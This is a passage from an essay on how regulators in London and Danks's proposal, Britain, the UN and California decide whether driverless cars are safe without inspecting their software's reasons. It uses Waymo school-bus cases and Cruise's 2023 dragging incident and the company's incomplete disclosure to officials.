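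Waymo made a more specific comparison with human drivers after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and the company's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, this is good evidence that the car braked quickly. But the comparison apparently starts when the child came into view, and an attentive driver who had noticed the other children and the crossing guard might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools during drop-off and pick-up hours, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

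## How regulators decide without inspecting a car's reasons

Hardly anyone who meets a driverless car will have read its recall reports or worked out its crash rate. Most people depend on officials to decide whether it should be on the road, and those officials can't simply look inside the software and see why it brakes. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the existing ways of approving cars and drivers won't work for flexible cars, and propose approving them in stages, as regulators approve new drugs. (Alex John London was Danks's colleague at Carnegie Mellon.)

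### Why fixed tests are not enough

Governments approve vehicles and drivers separately. A vehicle has to meet performance standards, such as stopping within a set distance from a set speed. These standards work because regulators know the conditions in which the brakes will operate, or can leave the driver to judge them. With ordinary cruise control, for example, the driver decides whether the road is suitable. A driverless car has to identify the kind of situation it is in before choosing what to do. London and Danks argue that regulators can't write performance standards for every situation because nobody can list them all.

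A driving test doesn't cover every situation a driver will meet. Examiners assume that someone who knows the rules and can drive a simple course will cope with the rest. That assumption is fairly safe for people, but not for a car's planning software that has learned to slow down for an irrelevant cue, such as a brick building.

Passing fixed tests is not enough to show that a car is safe, but such tests can still keep unsafe cars off the road. A regulator could require every new release to pass a thousand varied simulations of a stopped school bus, and any release that failed would clearly not be ready.

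### Approval in stages

London and Danks would have the regulator approve what they call an ensemble: the hardware, the software, and the developers' assumptions about where the car will drive and what it will meet there. A delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots is one ensemble. The identical truck sent to any address in the city is another, and needs its own approval. The process would go roughly as follows:

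1. In early-phase testing, engineers use simulators and closed tracks to find out where the car fails. They vary the conditions systematically and record the limits within which it works.
2. In transitional testing, the car drives on selected public roads, first in easy conditions and then in harder ones. Testers choose situations that will challenge it.
3. In confirmatory testing, the car does its intended job under the supervision of trained engineers, who log and investigate each intervention. This stage measures how reliable the car is when nobody controls the conditions.
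4. The regulator approves the car for the kinds of situation in which it met the benchmarks, and goes on monitoring it. The regulator can demand changes or stop the service.

The second stage differs most from simply accumulating miles. London and Danks consider a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" relatively uninformative because it leaves out where and in what conditions the car drove. The invented car fails at one dark junction in twenty, so testers who switch off the traffic lights need 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. If they instead wait for dark junctions in ordinary driving, where one junction in a hundred is dark, they need to drive through about 5,900 junctions for the same chance.

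The regulator London and Danks propose could also compel a company to hand over all its data from design, development and testing, and would keep trade secrets confidential. They expect this data to reveal roughly why a car performs as it does, which understanding-based trust requires. That expectation was more plausible in 2018 than it is for an end-to-end planner, because even the planner's own engineers may not know why it acts as it does.

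The comparison with drugs is weakest after approval, because a pill's chemistry stays the same while a robotaxi company may change its software many times. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes. If that meant repeating every stage, it would delay every update, including safety corrections such as the one for school buses, which Waymo sent out in under three weeks. Regulators could ask for less testing after smaller changes, but it is hard to tell which changes are small. The school-bus fault came from new predictions about other road users, and a change like that does not obviously affect how the car treats a stopped bus.

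Drug trials also use volunteers, whereas pedestrians near a test car have not agreed to take part. London and Danks accept this objection but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, so somebody should have the power to halt the experiment.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A statement of safety principles will guide the minister who authorises the cars. The government published a draft in its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which ran until 9 September. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the final version should go before Parliament next year.

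The British standard is a careful and competent driver, which is a higher bar than the average driver used as the benchmark for Waymo's crash record. If careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers (an invented figure), a car with 30% fewer than average would make the roads safer but still fall short of the standard. The consultation cites Waymo's record, but that record isn't enough to determine whether the cars meet the British standard.

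The draft sets no numerical target because, the government says, British fleets will be too small for some time to produce statistically significant results, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise. Officials will instead assess how cars behave in simulators, on tracks and on roads. The ten draft principles include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, and driving in a way that other road users understand, which would help pedestrians in particular.

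The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework to automated cars in pilot services. The adapted framework makes "careful and competent" easier to assess, but London and Danks's doubt about driving tests still applies, since a car could pass by relying on shortcuts. The government considered a principle of explainability but left it out, saying that other parts of the framework could deal with explainability better.

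Those other parts also cover software updates. The conditions of a car's authorisation can require the company to keep the car up to date, and a separate regulator will monitor cars in use. The government has not yet consulted on the details of authorisation, so it is still undecided which updates will need new approval.

### The UN's safety case and audit

British cars will also have to meet an international regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026. The regulation should take effect in early 2027 in countries that belong to the underlying agreement and have not opted out. A parallel version covers countries such as the United States and Canada, which would have to write it into their own law.

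The regulation depends on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. For example, a company might claim that its cars wait for stopped school buses. It would use test results to show that the cars detect the flashing lights and that nothing in the software overrides the decision to wait. An assessor can then challenge either point. In Waymo's case, the second point was false because the rule about priority vehicles overrode the decision to wait.

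According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on the safety case, the company's safety management and reports from cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests. Auditors examine how the company manages safety over the car's whole life. Simulators and other test environments must also meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026), which matters because simulators can miss shortcuts.

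Much of the evidence regulators use concerns the company's conduct. A favorable audit shows that the company looks for faults and corrects them, which is useful because no assessor could repeat all the company's tests. But a well-run company can still miss a fault, and because it writes its own safety case, the case may omit a danger that nobody there has thought of.

When the software changes, the audited management system has to cover the new version too. The regulation also bans systems that modify themselves by learning in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. This excludes what Roff and Danks call learning autonomy, so two cars with the same approved software shouldn't start behaving differently from each other as they drive. The ban doesn't address faults introduced by an update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European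 Commission proposed in October to require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and such a plan might have helped in Wuhan.

### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026 that somewhat resemble London and Danks's stages. A company first tests with a driver on board, then without one, and then applies to deploy its cars to the public. Most cars need 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

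Waymo's fleet now drives 50,000 miles in a little over two hours. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A car that crashed three times as often would still have a 55% chance of finishing the 50,000-mile driverless stage without one. Those miles would expose a very bad car but provide little evidence about one that is moderately worse than a human driver.

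Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV also requires companies to report collisions, hard braking and, for driverless cars, occasions when a car got stuck. Companies must also describe their safety case, including how they have dealt with the risks specific to machine learning. The rules don't prescribe a particular test for shortcuts. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says that no single safety standard exists for these systems. It asks only for a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, because the evidence itself may be technical and voluminous. London and Danks's regulator would receive all the evidence, whereas DMV officials can request more only if they know what to ask for.

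The DMV has also stopped collecting reports of every time a test driver switches off the automation. It found that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, since many of the takeovers were routine precautions. Companies now report a takeover only if the system malfunctioned or its performance was degraded. This excludes many uninformative reports, but it may also exclude cases in which the software is working as designed and is about to do something dangerous. It is unclear, for example, whether it would have counted as a malfunction if a test driver had stopped a Waymo from driving around a school bus.

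A company needs an amended permit to change things like the area, road types or hours in which its cars operate, or to raise their top speed by more than 15 mph. New software is not on the list of changes that require an amendment. The release that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses would apparently not have needed a new application, although the DMV expects companies to keep their safety cases current.

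| Rules | Main evidence | What it mostly concerns | When the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| London and Danks's proposal | tests in chosen situations; all development data | behaviour and internal workings | new evaluation |
| Britain (draft principles) | simulator, track and road tests | behaviour | conditions of authorisation; details unsettled |
| UN regulation | safety case, audit, reports from cars in use | the company's conduct | audited management system covers the change |
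| California | test miles, incident reports, description of the safety case | behaviour and the company's account of its engineering | no new permit unless listed conditions change |

California's rules also address robotaxis obstructing emergency services. During the power cut, one San Francisco official waited 53 minutes on the phone for a company to answer. Since July, companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of a request. Officials can check whether companies meet both time limits without knowing how the cars make decisions.

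### Cruise in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise published two reviews in January 2024, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side. Because of this mistake, the car pulled out of traffic, which is often sensible after a minor bump. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been a collision and would not have driven on without finding out more.

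This was the car's failure, and regulators could not have predicted it from a crash rate, because people very rarely end up under a robotaxi. A test with a dummy might have revealed it. London and Danks's questions for regulators had included how quickly and safely a car can recover after misidentifying its situation. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

Cruise's failure began the next day, when its staff met DMV officials. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Those at the meeting tried to show what had happened by playing the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody told them about the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators,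 among other things, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive. Cruise commissioned the review, so its findings against the company are more convincing than its finding on intent.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the separate grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The misrepresentation is arguably more serious for a regulator who can't inspect a car's reasons. An incomplete account of a crash casts doubt on everything else the company has submitted, including its test results, whereas a faulty response to collisions makes only one part of the software suspect.

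Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. It can also suspend a permit, after 30 days' notice, over information that is "incorrect or misleading", without having to prove intent. Previously, the DMV could also suspend a permit immediately if the cars were "not safe", but now it must show an imminent hazard. In return, it gained milder measures, such as shrinking a fleet or keeping it off the road in bad weather. It may use these sooner than it would have used a full suspension, which could end a company's business.

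### Trusting the company and the agency

An obvious objection is that a passenger who couldn't judge the car now has to judge a company and a government agency, and she knows little about how they make decisions either. The agency depends on the company for most of its evidence. London and Danks concede that their regulator might come to serve the industry it oversees. California's final rules contain many changes that companies asked for, including the end of disengagement reports. Some of these changes were reasonable, but a passenger can't easily tell which.

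The usual reply is that people can question and punish companies and agencies. Henschke counts this oversight as part of what deserves trust. In California, whoever signs a company's reports does so under penalty of perjury, and the company can demand a hearing if the DMV suspends its permit. The car itself can't testify or learn from a suspension.

The Cruise case shows that regulators do impose sanctions. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks of its permit suspension. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and was fined another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion on them. The fines were very small compared with that spending, so losing the permit was probably the stronger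 deterrent.

But a sanction deters a company from hiding a fault only if the company is likely to be caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that admitting a fault would cost a company $20 million and being caught hiding it would cost $1 billion. A company that cared only about money would hide the fault if it thought the chance of being caught was below 2%. Evidence from people the company doesn't control keeps that chance high. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, and much of the evidence about Waymo and school buses came from journalists and school districts. Since July, California police have also been able to issue a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law.

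Sanctions are less useful when a company doesn't know about the fault either. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging within hours and could have told the DMV. But no threat could have made Waymo's engineers report the school-bus fault before they found it, or could make a company report that its planner slows for a building if it hasn't noticed. Regulators would have to require companies to look for such faults, for instance by erasing the pedestrian from a sample of recorded scenes and reporting how often the car still slows. This could be part of a safety case, and regulators could check the result without understanding the network.
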